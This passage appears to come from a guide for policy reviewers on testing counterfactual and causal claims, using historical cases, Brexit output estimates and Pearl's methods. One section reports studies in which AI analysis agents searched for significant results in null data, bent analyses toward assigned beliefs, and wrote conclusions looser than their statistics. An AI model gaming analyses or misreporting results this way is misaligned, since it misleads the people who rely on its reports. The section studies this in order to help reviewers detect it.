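A plausible antecedent does not guarantee a different outcome. A few ballots could have made Gore president, but the claim that this would have kept the peace needs its own evidence. Readers easily confuse the two because an event that nearly happened feels as if it would have mattered.

In *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* (2021), Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock studied four supposed turning points in US-China relations. After interviewing 15 experts and reading the work of many more, they sorted American opinion into four schools of thought and estimated the probability each school would give to five possible futures. They then changed one piece of history at a time and re-estimated the probabilities. If the United States had pressed Taiwan more consistently to prepare its defences, the school most worried about China would have lowered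 its estimate of a Chinese military attack within ten years only from 39 to 32 per cent. None of the four changes made a likely future unlikely. All these figures are the researchers' estimates of what experts believe, and the project was a pilot. It suggests that experts give these events more weight in argument than their own beliefs justify, but it can't show what China would have done.

### Closeness in time

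The more time passes between antecedent and consequent, the more chances other events have to intervene. The political scientist James Fearon illustrates this with cellular automata, simple computer models in which each cell of a grid changes according to fixed rules. They are predictable in the short term, but even they become unpredictable in the long term. The reviewer therefore notes how many years a claim covers and counts the links in its causal chain.

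A long chain can look sensible and still be weak because the chances of the links multiply, as in the four-step story about the speed cameras. Suppose an adviser writes that rescuing a bank in March would have prevented a recession. In this story, depositors would have left their money in the bank, other banks would have avoided runs, lending would have continued, firms would have kept investing, employers would have kept their staff, and households would have kept spending. If each link is 85 per cent likely given the ones before, the chance that all six hold is 0.85⁶, or about 38 per cent. Each link would have to be about 89 per cent likely for the whole story to be more likely than not.

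But 38 per cent is the chance of this particular story, and other routes may lead to the same outcome. Even if lending had dried up, strong exports might have kept the economy growing. If there is a 30 per cent chance of avoiding a recession when the chain breaks, the total chance of avoiding one is 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.30, or about 57 per cent. Growth would then probably have followed the rescue, though quite possibly not for the reasons the adviser gave. Lebow asks writers to specify whether they are predicting one particular world, a set of worlds that share some feature, or any world other than the actual one. A long chain weakens the first kind of claim most. Its uncertainty doesn't show that the recession was bound to happen, because the actual events passed through many uncertain steps too.

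Fearon would consider only counterfactuals whose causes lie close to their effects and work through well-understood mechanisms. Lebow finds this extraordinarily restrictive. The political scientist Steven Weber objects that it rewards scholars for staying close to what existing theories cover. Levy would allow longer causal chains if the writer admits that claims based on them are much less certain. This is a sensible rule for policy advice, since many policies take years to work. He also notes that some quantities, such as the value of the stock market, are easier to predict over a long period than a short one.

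A preference for short chains can also mislead someone who is assigning blame, because the last link is not always the most important cause. A dropped pass near the end of a football game may have decided the result, but so did many earlier plays.

### Redirecting events

Even if the antecedent would have changed history at first, a later event or reaction might have brought it back towards its original course. Many accounts of the Vietnam War treat the Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 as an important cause of American escalation. But McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon come along. If the United States was already close to escalating, preventing the attack at Pleiku might only have delayed the decision.

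Whether a counterfactual claim is true can depend on the date it specifies. Suppose an event that could trigger escalation had a 30 per cent chance of happening in any given year. The chance of at least one in three years would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. "Without Pleiku, there would have been no escalation that year" could then be true even though "without Pleiku, there would have been no escalation by 1968" was probably false.

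The next trigger could be deliberate. Levy points out that the United States could have provoked an incident and blamed the other side. He makes a similar argument about the First World War. Lebow argues that if the archduke had lived, Russia's growing strength would have forced the German army to adopt a more defensive strategy by 1917, making war much less likely. Levy finds this forecast plausible, and thinks Germany's leaders would have too, which would have given them a strong motive to fight before it came true. The more convincing such a forecast is, the more reason those who would lose by it have to prevent it.

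Ludendorff's plan has this problem as well. If France and Russia had each added half as many men as Germany, the numerical gap between the two sides would not have changed. For policy advice, the reviewer should list everyone the change would have hurt and ask how each could have responded. For example, a rival firm could have cut its prices, or a court could have blocked the order.

A change may have lasting effects even if events later return to their original course. Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker argue that the Spanish Armada of 1588 could easily have landed an army and conquered England, but that England would soon have freed itself once a weaker king succeeded to the Spanish throne. Lebow replies that even a brief occupation might have had lasting effects they did not consider. Since nobody can trace every later consequence, he recommends examining the most likely course of events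 that would undo the result.

### Comparison with rival counterfactuals

Levy's and Lebow's accounts of 1917 start from the same antecedent and reach opposite conclusions. Either can seem convincing on its own, so a reviewer has to judge them side by side. Harvey recommends comparing three worlds. Most writers on Iraq compare the actual world, in which Bush was president and there was a war, with one in which Gore was president and there was peace. They neglect the third, in which Gore was president and there was a war anyway. The reviewer should ask for the strongest argument that the antecedent would have changed nothing, and test it by the same criteria as the original claim. For 1914, Levy would start by asking whether the other conditions that led Germany to choose war would have lasted another two or three years.

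Comparison is also the best protection against a charge from Richard Evans, a historian of Nazi Germany. He argues that counterfactual history is full of wishful thinking, and that its mostly conservative authors rewrite the past to suit their present politics. He adds that historians prefer to find so many causes for an event that it would still have happened without any one of them.

Ferguson replies that much of the literature comes from philosophers, political scientists and game theorists, and that people in the past did face real choices. He also points out that Evans writes counterfactuals too. Evans has argued, for instance, that civil war would probably have followed if the plotters had killed Hitler in July 1944. This shows how hard counterfactuals are to avoid, but any particular one could still be wishful thinking. Levy concedes that scholars who stress chance and those who stress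 social forces often reach opposite conclusions about the same events, as Carr warned. *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (Goertz and Levy, 2005) includes both Lebow's argument that the First World War depended on chance and Schroeder's that it was unavoidable.

A reviewer can ask for a rival account without knowing an adviser's motives. An adviser who says that firmness would have prevented a war should explain why it would not have made the war start sooner. If the adviser can answer only that firmness is generally wise, they have assumed the conclusion.

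### What a reader can check from the text

A reviewer can start on all seven criteria with nothing but the draft, but can't finish most of them without knowing the case.

| Criterion | What the draft shows | What takes further knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal rewrite | How the antecedent comes about and how many changes it needs | Whether the people in charge could have chosen it, and nearly did |
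| Cotenability | Assumptions that contradict each other | Conflicts that depend on unstated facts |
| Established generalisations | Which generalisation supports each step | Whether it has held in similar cases |
| Historical accuracy | Whether the facts have dates and sources | Whether they are right and complete |
| Closeness in time | The number of years and links | How likely each link is |
| Redirecting events | Whether the adviser considers how others would react | Who could have reacted, and how strongly |
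| Rival counterfactuals | Whether there is a rival account | Whether it is the best one available |

Elster could find the fault in Fogel's argument with a rough knowledge of how cars and trains work, whereas Harvey had to study the people who would have surrounded a President Gore. Fogel himself warned that a "casual interloper" cannot know what is special about a particular historical problem. Checking generalisations may require a different expert from the other criteria, since an economist who knows what usually follows a bank rescue may know little about the particular bank being rescued.

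It makes sense to check the text first, because a contradiction is easy to find and can be enough to reject a claim, however well the adviser knows the history. Passing these checks counts for much less than failing them, especially when a model wrote the draft, because a model can supply a mechanism, a generalisation and a rival account on request, whether or not any of them is sound. The reviewer should therefore send the claims that matter most to the recommendation to someone who knows the case. If nobody is available, the reviewer should mark those claims as untested, even if the draft passes every check.

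## Check the estimated baseline when a policy has comparison cases

When a government starts a job scheme in one region, other regions usually go without it. Sarajevo and the Cuban missile crisis have no such comparison cases, but here an analyst can use the other regions' records to estimate the baseline as a number. That estimate still depends on an assumption about events that never took place, and the reviewer has to find that assumption and decide whether to believe it.

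### Potential outcomes and identification

Statisticians give every case two potential outcomes. For a region, these are its unemployment rate with the scheme, Y(1), and its rate without it, Y(0). The scheme's effect on that region is Y(1) − Y(0), but the records contain only one of these rates. For a region that had the scheme, Y(0) is the baseline, and the analyst has to estimate it from regions without the scheme.

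*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) separates identification, which shows that the data can yield the effect under stated assumptions, from estimation, which calculates it. In the invented subsidy example, records of two million firms would make the misleading gap of 46 percentage points more precise but no closer to the true effect of 10, because the error is in identification. Comparing firms separately within the growing and stagnant groups removes the error if growth is the only confounder.

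Such a clean repair is rarely possible with real records. Chou et al. (2026), in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, tested an AI agent on data from an American job-training experiment that the economist Robert LaLonde made famous. If an analyst drops the experiment's control group and compares the trainees with people from a national household survey, the trainees appear to earn $15,205 less. With a different survey, the gap is $8,498. Both figures are badly biased as estimates of the program's effect because few of the survey respondents resembled the trainees.

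### Difference-in-differences

Suppose that unemployment in the region with the scheme falls from 10 to 7 per cent, while in a neighbouring region without it the rate falls from 9 to 8. A press release would credit the scheme with the whole fall of 3 points. But the neighbour's rate fell by 1 point without any scheme. If the treated region's rate would have fallen by the same amount, its baseline is 9, and the effect is minus 2:

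(7 − 10) − (8 − 9) = −2

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The two regions can start from different levels, but the method assumes that their rates would have moved in parallel without the policy. If a new car plant would have cut the treated region's rate by a further point anyway, the baseline is 8 and the scheme's effect is half what the analyst reports. A reviewer should ask for both regions' figures for several years before the policy. Parallel trends in those years make the assumption more believable but don't prove it, since the car plant might open in the same month as the scheme.

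The policy must also have no effect on the comparison region. If the scheme drew employers away from the neighbouring region, unemployment there fell less than it otherwise would have, and the estimate of the scheme's effect is too large.

### Trials, cut-offs and instruments

In a randomised trial of job training, a lottery decides which jobseekers get the training. This makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the training's effect. The estimate depends on the researchers following the lottery and tracing both groups afterwards. If trainees who found no work stop answering the survey, the training looks more effective than it was.

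Regression discontinuity uses a rule with a cut-off. If towns with unemployment above 8 per cent receive a grant, the analyst compares towns at 8.1 per cent with towns at 7.9 and treats the jump in outcomes at the cut-off as the grant's effect. Towns just above and just below the cut-off must be alike in everything except the grant. This assumption fails if mayors can manipulate their figures to qualify, or if another programme uses the same cut-off. The estimate is also a poor guide to the grant's effect in towns at 15 per cent.

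An instrumental variable makes people more likely to take up a policy but affects the outcome in no other way. Suppose a ministry picks firms at random and sends them a letter about a subsidy. Among those firms, 50 per cent take the subsidy and 43 per cent hire. Among the rest, 20 per cent take it and 40 per cent hire. The letter raised take-up by 30 points and hiring by 3, so the subsidy raised the hiring rate by 3 ÷ 30, or 10 percentage points, among firms that took it because of the letter. This assumes the letter discouraged no firm from taking the subsidy. The calculation is also invalid if the letter advertised a free recruitment service, because that could raise hiring by itself.

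### Synthetic control

Governments seldom assign national policies by lottery or cut-off, and no single country is a convincing match for another. Synthetic control instead uses a weighted average of several comparison units. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, and a computer searches for the ones that minimise the squared gaps between the average and the treated unit before the policy. The analyst then keeps the weights fixed and uses the average after the policy as the estimated baseline.

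In this invented case, output starts at 100 in every region and the policy begins in 2022.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated region | 100 | 104 | 108 | 107 |
| Region A | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 |
| Region B | 100 | 106 | 112 | 116 |
| Half A, half B | 100 | 104 | 108 | 111 |

Equal weights reproduce the treated region exactly up to 2021. The baseline for 2022 is therefore 111, and the estimated effect is minus 4. Because the weights cannot be negative or exceed 1 in total, the baseline always lies within the range of outcomes in real places. For the same reason, no blend of A and B can match a region that was outgrowing both, and an analyst in that position should give up the method.

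Analysts judge the fit by the typical size of the gaps between the baseline and the actual outcome before the policy. A poor fit rules the baseline out, but a close fit can be luck, because with many comparison units and few years, some blend of units will match almost anything. Alabrese, Edenhofer and colleagues (2026) therefore add a harder test in *Measuring the Regional Economic Cost of Brexit*. They pretend the policy began several years before it did, choose weights using only data from before that pretend start, and check how well the blend predicts the years they held back.

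To judge whether a gap is unusual, analysts run placebo tests. They treat each comparison unit in turn as if it had adopted the policy, build a synthetic version of it from the others, and record the gap. With 20 comparison units there are 21 gaps, including the real one. If the policy did nothing and every unit is equally likely to show the largest gap, the treated unit will do so by chance 1 time in 21, so a treated unit with the largest gap has a rank-based p-value of about 4.8 per cent. With only 10 comparison units the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 11, so no result could pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. Alabrese and colleagues count only the comparison units, which would give the most extreme result a p-value of zero, so a reviewer should check which units an author counted.

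Units whose estimated baseline fits poorly before the policy tend to show large gaps after it, even if the policy had no effect. Many analysts therefore rank units by the size of the gap after the policy relative to the gap before it. Ranking first shows that the treated unit diverged unusually far from its baseline after that date, but not that the policy was the cause. Another shock in the same place and years could produce the same rank.

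### What Brexit did to British output

Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, left in January 2020, and began trading with it under a new agreement in January 2021. *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), estimates what the decision cost. British politicians and commentators have quoted the result widely.

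The paper compares British GDP per head with that of up to 33 advanced economies, using data from 2006 to early 2025. It averages the results of five ways of weighting those countries: equally, by GDP, by trade with Britain, by GDP divided by distance, and by synthetic control. By early 2025 British GDP per head had risen by 4 per cent since the referendum, 6 to 10 per cent less than in the comparison groups. The average shortfall was 8 per cent. In the synthetic control, the United States has a weight of 61.4 per cent, followed by Estonia with 10.9, Greece with 9.5 and Italy with 6.7. In the placebo tests, Britain ranked last for GDP among thirty-odd countries, which gives a p-value of about 3 per cent.

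Bloom and colleagues also ran a difference-in-differences analysis of about 7,000 British firms, comparing those that had depended heavily on the EU with those that had not. Their measure of dependence averages six things, including exports, imports and staff from EU countries. The two groups were already growing at different rates before the vote, so their output would not have moved in parallel without it. The researchers therefore tested whether the gap in growth rates changed after 2016, which assumes that it would otherwise have stayed the same. This method gives a loss of about 6 per cent of GDP. It probably misses some of the damage, because firms with no EU business still sold to firms that had it. According to its abstract, the latest version of the paper, with data to the end of 2025, keeps the range of 6 to 8 per cent for GDP but lowers the estimated loss of investment from 12–18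 per cent to 12–13 per cent.

Other researchers have since shown how much the estimate depends on the study's design. Hale (2026), in *Growth Mais-day*, a Resolution Foundation briefing, used synthetic control throughout and changed only the characteristics on which the blend had to match Britain. The estimated loss was 4.3 per cent when the blend was matched on GDP per head, employment, population and output per hour, and 10.4 per cent when it was matched on GDP per head, education and openness to trade.

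Alabrese and colleagues varied the comparison units instead. They formed all 31 possible combinations of five sets (European regions, US states, and the G20, OECD and EU countries) and gave more weight to the combinations that did best in the held-back years. The best one counts for about 22 per cent of the result and the top five for about 71 per cent. The estimated loss in annual output is 7 to 8 per cent up to 2023. With quarterly GDP figures, for which they used seven combinations, the estimate is only 3 to 5 points by 2025. They suggest that annual figures cover some sectors better, but GDP is also meant to cover every sector, so the difference needs a better explanation. A footnote in the June 2026 version still marks the share of districts that lost output, about 70 per cent, as awaiting an author's confirmation, and an adviser should not quote that share until it is confirmed.

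*How Brexit is estimated to have hit the UK economy*, a Reuters summary in the Miami Herald, describes two other methods. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) worked from studies of past trade deals, and the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR) used its model of the economy.

| Estimate | Design | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, countries | Five weightings of up to 33 economies | 8% of GDP per head by early 2025 (6–10%) |
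| Bloom and colleagues, firms | Difference-in-differences | About 6% of GDP |
| Hale | Synthetic control, varied predictors | 4.3–10.4% of GDP per head by mid-2025 |
| Alabrese and colleagues | Synthetic control, varied comparison units | 3–5 points of quarterly GDP, or 7–8% of annual output |
| NIESR | Economic model | 2–3% of GDP per head by 2023 |
| OBR | Past trade deals | 4% of productivity in the long run |

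Critics object most strongly to the comparison countries. Jessop, an economist linked to the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, argues in *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’* that the United States was the outlier after 2016 because of cheap energy, a large fiscal stimulus and the AI boom. The United States has a weight of 61.4 per cent in the British baseline, so if 5 points of American growth came from advantages that Britain would never have shared, they raise the baseline by about 3 points. Jessop prefers France and Germany as benchmarks. Britain has done slightly worse than France since 2016 and slightly better than Germany, and neither comparison shows a gap close to 8 per cent.

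The other weightings partly answer Jessop. Weighting countries by GDP and distance favours Britain's large neighbours in northern Europe, and it still gives a loss of 6 per cent. Bloom and colleagues add that Brexit probably hurt those neighbours too, which would make the British loss look smaller than it was. Choosing two countries after seeing how everyone performed is also the kind of freedom that synthetic control is meant to remove. But Jessop's argument for Germany is reasonable, because it suffered from high energy prices as Britain did. The disagreement depends on whether a Britain inside the EU would have shared Germany's bad decade, which no choice of weights based on data from before 2016 can settle.

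Critics have also attacked the matching period. The Centre for European Reform, a pro-European think tank, based its earlier estimates on data from 2009 to 2016. In *The cost of Brexit to June 2022*, its economist John Springford responds to the criticism that growth in those years was catch-up after the financial crisis and would have ended anyway. This criticism has less force against Bloom and colleagues, who start in 2006, before the crisis. Gudgin, writing for the think tank Policy Exchange, objects that the Centre's method uses different countries for different variables. This is a question of cotenability. One blend of countries may be best for output and another for investment, but the two results then describe two different imaginary Britains, and an adviser should be careful about combining them in one story.

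Objections about later shocks are harder to answer. In ThinkScotland's *Three reasons why you should never trust a “doppelgänger”* (2026), Jessop argues that the method cannot separate the effects of Brexit from those of the pandemic and the energy crisis. The timing partly answers the objection about energy. According to Centre for European Reform's *Are the costs of Brexit big or small?* (2023), the gap had reached about 5 per cent by December 2021, before the worst of the energy crisis, measured against a doppelgänger that gave the United States a weight of only 30 per cent. On the pandemic, Bloom and colleagues found that the firms hit hardest by Brexit were not the ones hit hardest by Covid, and they adjusted for each firm's own report of how Covid affected it. Jessop replies that firms with EU customers may have suffered simply because Germany and other large European economies were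 weak. Adjusting for Covid does not remove that confounder.

*Leaving EU Behind?* (Hale, Hunsaker and Pittaway, 2026) tested two rival explanations, using goods exports rather than GDP. Across 29 rich economies, it found no clear link between energy-price shocks and export performance, and Swiss and Swedish exporters grew despite shocks like Britain's. Competition from China seemed to hurt exporters, but Britain's exports were the least exposed in the G7. After allowing for both factors, Britain still had the largest unexplained shortfall in the sample. Its goods exports had tracked those of the other G7 countries until the new trade agreement took effect in January 2021. This is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because services make up 59 per cent of British exports and have done much better.

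Jessop's last objection is that 8 per cent is implausible because it would have made Britain the fastest-growing G7 economy except for the United States. That comparison uses total GDP, which Britain's rapid population growth has raised. The estimate implies that GDP per head would have grown by roughly 12 per cent since the referendum, or about 1.3 per cent a year, instead of 4 per cent. Hale and colleagues give the same annual rate for Britain in the decade before the pandemic. So the baseline is not absurd given Britain's past growth, although it assumes that Britain would have escaped its neighbours' slowdown.

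The estimated gap also shrank by about 1 percentage point when official statisticians revised British GDP upwards in September 2025, according to *The macro impact of Brexit*, an online tool that lets readers drop or reweight the comparison countries. An adviser can defend the claim that Brexit reduced British output, but "Brexit cost Britain 8 per cent" presents an average of five contested numbers as a measurement.

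### What to ask about an estimate

HM Treasury's *Magenta Book*, the UK central government's guidance on evaluation, is the official standard for this work. It uses "intervention" for any government activity intended to bring about change, which is broader than do(X). Its Annex A covers experimental and quasi-experimental methods, including the kinds of design described above, and theory-based methods, which evaluators can use when there is no comparison group, according to the UK government's *Resources for evaluating policy in government* (2025). A reviewer can ask which of these methods produced a figure and send the figure back if none did. The UK government's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) lists transparency and artificial intelligence among the six areas substantially revised in May 2026.

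As well as naming the method, the draft should state, in terms of the case itself, the assumption that identifies the effect. A minister may not know how to judge "We assume parallel trends" but can dispute "Without the vote, British output per head would have kept pace with a weighted average of other countries, three-fifths of it the United States." The adviser should then name the events that would break the assumption and say whether any of them happened. For most policies, these include other reforms in the same year, effects that spilled over into the comparison cases, and shocks that hit one side harder.

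Some confounders will be missing from the records, so the reviewer should ask how strong a hidden one would have to be to explain the result away. A common measure of this is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. For a ratio R between two rates, it equals R + √(R × (R − 1)). In the subsidy example, 78 per cent of subsidised firms hired and 32 per cent of the others did, so R is 2.4 and the E-value is about 4.3. A hidden factor could account for the whole association if it were 4.3 times as common among subsidised firms as among the others and made hiring 4.3 times as likely. A factor weaker than that on both counts could explain only part of the association. Growth comes close to this threshold, since growing firms were 4 times as common in the subsidised group and growth made hiring up to 4 times as likely. Allowing for growth therefore reduces the ratio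 from 2.4 to 1.2.

The amount of confounding needed to explain away an estimate is of little use until it is compared with plausible confounders. For Brexit, other shocks specific to Britain would together have to have lowered GDP per head by 8 per cent to account for the whole headline estimate, and by 4 per cent to account for half of it. Critics should make the same comparison. Someone who blames energy prices, for example, should say how many of the 8 points those prices explain.

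The reviewer should also ask how many specifications the analyst tried, meaning versions of the analysis with different comparison cases, years, variables or methods. Hale published both ends of the range, from 4.3 to 10.4 per cent. An adviser who ran the same models but reported only one end could have called Brexit a modest loss or a disaster, and readers who checked the calculation would have found no error.

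### When an AI agent has run the analysis

AI agents can now choose the method, write the code and write the summary. Sawarni and colleagues gave a leading language model 174 causal questions with real datasets, mostly from published political science. It named the right kind of method in 81 per cent of cases, but got the whole design right in only 38 per cent. The design included the outcome, the cut-off or comparison group, and the variables to adjust for. A correct label such as "difference-in-differences" is therefore weak evidence that the analysis is sound.

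Code that runs without an error message is also weak evidence that an estimate is correct. *CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) checked 426 analyses whose code ran this way. Of these, 15.5 per cent gave no usable estimate or one more than 50 per cent away from the reference answer. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, 27.2 per cent failed. In one regression discontinuity task, models from two companies returned the same wrong answer, 5.075 instead of 1.428, so agreement between models does not confirm an estimate.

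In a further test, the models had to commit to a design before they saw the data. They recovered both the estimate and its margin of error in 15.0 per cent of cases, and in 51.5 per cent when the researchers supplied the correct design and its technical conventions. A human expert who chooses the design can therefore help a great deal, but must still check the result. Chou and colleagues report that a model given a fixed plan and specialised tools did better, recovering the true effect in nine of ten datasets. *InterveneBench* (2026), a test built on 744 policy studies, warns that models may also do better on published cases because they may have seen the original study in training.

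An agent can also run many versions of a sound analysis and report the one that looks best. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A valid test would find a significant effect about 5 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect in 54 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol in 88 per cent, and the highest rate among the four was 98 per cent. The request invited a search, so these rates don't apply to every task, but a client who wants a strong report makes much the same request. Some agents corrected for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem because the data had already influenced which tests they counted.

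An AI agent, unlike a human analyst, can start again with no memory of its first attempt. The remedy is therefore to rerun the agent on many subsamples of the data and record how often it picks the same analysis, both overall and when the result happens to look favourable. Dividing the favourable rate by the overall rate gives a multiplier, which was 2.42 for one agent, GPT-6-Luna, on data about immigration and support for welfare. A p-value of 0.03 should arise by chance in 3 per cent of datasets. If the agent is 2.42 times as likely to report the analysis in those datasets, such a result will arise in 2.42 × 3, or about 7 per cent of its reports, and is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. The method requires the data and the original prompt, and does not cover a person who rewrote the prompt after seeing the first results.

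AI agents can produce biased results even when nobody asks for them. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) assigned some agents the belief that immigration weakens support for the welfare state and others the opposite belief. They instructed every agent to analyse the same survey data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models and chose one to report, and the two groups tended to reach opposite conclusions. When both saw a small negative association in an early model, an anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. The groups still disagreed after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real link.

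Reading the finished reports did not expose this. Across four topics, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86 per cent of 160 analyses, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they checked, though the experts often disagreed. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a lobbyist could commission a hundred for less than $170 and publish the one that best supported their position. Miao and colleagues propose reporting an m-value, the share of reasonable analyses that would give a result at least as extreme as the published one. Agents can supply those analyses cheaply. The range of results will be too narrow if the agents all favour the same methods, but *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) found that AI analysts differ at mostly the same choices as human researchers. Having agents review each other's work did not remove the differences, and when agents did converge, they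 seemed to be copying examples.

An agent's summary can also depart from its statistics. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two agents to select the defensible result closest to a hypothesis. One agent's verdicts changed even though its regressions barely did. In one run, it admitted that the conclusion depended on the choice of summary measure, then used a looser rule than the test its main analysis called for. A reviewer should compare the wording of the conclusion with the estimates and margins of error, and check which test the agent had named before it saw the results.

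The best evidence of selective analysis is the session log. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helped a company's staff interpret experiments on real users. In some sessions the agent recommended dropping days with unfavourable readings, and some users asked whether any seven-day period was significant. The company now audits completed sessions for searches across measures or time periods, and checks whether anyone added exclusions or extended an experiment because of the results they had seen. A department that commissions an AI-run evaluation should accept the report only if it comes with the full session log, including every prompt and every model fitted.

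## Compare the two standards and choose between them

A claim can meet all the historians' criteria without any supporting data. A sound statistical estimate may not answer an adviser's question, because such estimates usually describe an average over many firms, regions or people, while much strategic advice concerns one decision by one government. Formal methods include a procedure for single cases, but it requires more knowledge than most advisers have.

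### Pearl's three steps

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its causes and unobserved background factors. Judea Pearl's *Structural counterfactuals* (2013) sets out three steps for answering a counterfactual question with such a model. The analyst infers the background factors from what happened, changes the antecedent, and recomputes the outcome.

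The University of Lübeck's *Counterfactuals*, a set of lecture slides, applies the steps to a pupil called Joe. The model has two equations:

homework = 0.5 × encouragement + a

score = 0.7 × encouragement + 0.4 × homework + b

Here a stands for everything else that affects Joe's homework, and b for everything else that affects his exam score. Joe received 0.5 units of encouragement, did 1 unit of homework and scored 1.5, so a = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and b = 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.75. To find what Joe would have scored with twice the homework, the analyst deletes the homework equation, sets homework to 2 and keeps b at 0.75. The score becomes 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.90, so the extra homework would have added 0.4.

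Inferring the background factors makes this a claim about Joe. If b averages zero across all pupils, the forecast for a typical pupil with the same encouragement and 2 units of homework is 1.15, which is less than Joe scored with half the homework. Using that forecast for Joe would be a mistake. An adviser makes the same mistake by comparing a region's actual employment with a forecast for an average region without the subsidy, because the difference then includes the effects of everything unusual about the region.

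Pearl also uses the steps to explain a pair of sentences. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". The first sentence keeps the known fact that Kennedy died, while the second removes Oswald's shot and leaves open whether Kennedy would have died. Advisers can confuse these two kinds of claim. Since there was no war, if the sanctions didn't prevent one, then either something else did or no war was coming. It doesn't follow that peace would have lasted without the sanctions.

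Language models can learn the procedure when the equation is simple. In *Counterfactual reasoning: an analysis of in-context emergence*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) trained small models on number sequences from equations of the form y = βx + u. The models learned to predict what y would have been with a different x and the same u. Policy analysts seldom agree on an equation. Joe's model, for instance, assumes that homework helps every pupil equally. If it helped some pupils and harmed others, we could not tell from one exam result which kind of pupil Joe was.

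### What a perfect trial leaves open

Suppose a flawless trial finds that 50 per cent of jobseekers who get training find work, against 30 per cent of those who don't. Training then raises the employment rate by 20 points. As with the hiring subsidy, the trial doesn't show for how many people it made the difference, because training may also have kept some people out of work. These two descriptions of 100 jobseekers fit the results equally well:

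| | Training never prevents work | Training prevents work as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Would find work either way | 30 | 0 |
| Would find work only with training | 20 | 50 |
| Would find work only without training | 0 | 30 |
| Would not find work either way | 50 | 20 |

In both columns, 50 people find work with training and 30 without it. The share for whom training made the difference therefore lies between 20 and 50 per cent. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; paper dates from 2000) gives the general rule. If the outcome occurs at rate p with the treatment and q without it, the share is at least p − q, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of p and 1 − q.

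For a person who got the training and found work, the chance that the training was necessary is between 20 in 50 and 50 in 50, or 40 to 100 per cent. An adviser who credits the scheme with one person's job needs this range. For a person who had no training and found no work, the chance that training would have been enough is between 20 in 70 and 50 in 70, or 29 to 71 per cent. This is the range to use when deciding whether to extend the scheme to the people it missed.

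The share is exactly 20 per cent only if training never prevents anyone from finding work. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) warns that this assumption may not hold in practice. A reviewer can test it by asking who might have done worse because of the policy.

Courts have often held a defendant responsible for a harm if exposure more than doubled its rate. Tian and Pearl show that this practice is cautious. Without confounding, the chance that the exposure was necessary is at least 1 − q/p, where p is the rate with exposure and q is the rate without it. This minimum is above one half when p is more than twice q. In the training example it is 40 per cent, so the trial neither establishes nor refutes that training was probably necessary for a given person's job.

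*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that more information about the cases can narrow the range. Suppose half the jobseekers have a school diploma, and 90 per cent of them find work with training and 50 per cent without it. In the other half, 10 per cent find work with training and 10 per cent without it. The averages are still 50 and 30 per cent, but the share for whom training made the difference is now 40 to 50 per cent in the group with diplomas and 0 to 10 per cent in the other, or 20 to 30 per cent overall. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the limits using partial knowledge of which variables affect which.

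Records of what people chose for themselves can add information that a trial lacks. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a man who chose to take a drug and died. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, which suggests only a 12.5 per cent chance that the drug caused his death. Outside the trial, 2 in 1,000 patients who chose the drug died, against 28 in 1,000 who refused it, and the two groups were the same size. Deaths among those who refused it therefore amount to 14 per 1,000 of all patients, which, based on the trial, is the total that would have died if nobody had taken the drug. This means that none of the patients who chose the drug would have died without it, so the drug caused the man's death.

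Tian and Pearl invented these numbers for illustration, and real records would seldom match so neatly. They use the same numbers for Mr B, who survived without the drug and is considering it. His risk is somewhere between 0.2 and 3.1 per cent, rather than the 0.2 per cent found among those who chose the drug or the 1.6 per cent found in the trial. A government that wants to extend a voluntary scheme to the firms that declined it faces the same problem, because those firms differ from both the volunteers and the average firm.

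All these calculations assume that the background factors stay the same between observation and action. Tian and Pearl consider this reasonable for a patient's genes, but less so for an economy, where shocks keep arriving and people react to one another. A range from a trial run three years ago may therefore be too narrow for a decision made today.

### Where the standards agree

Historians and formal theorists developed their standards separately, but many of their rules correspond.

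| Historians' criterion | Formal counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal rewrite | The nearest possible world, or replacing one equation under do(X) | Historians ask how the change came about |
| Cotenability | Equations that can all hold together | Replacing an equation can hide a conflict |
| Established generalisations | The equations themselves | Historians accept looser rules |
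| Historical accuracy | Inferring the background factors | Historians rely more on documents |
| Redirecting events | Backup causes and strategic responses | A model has only those that the analyst included |
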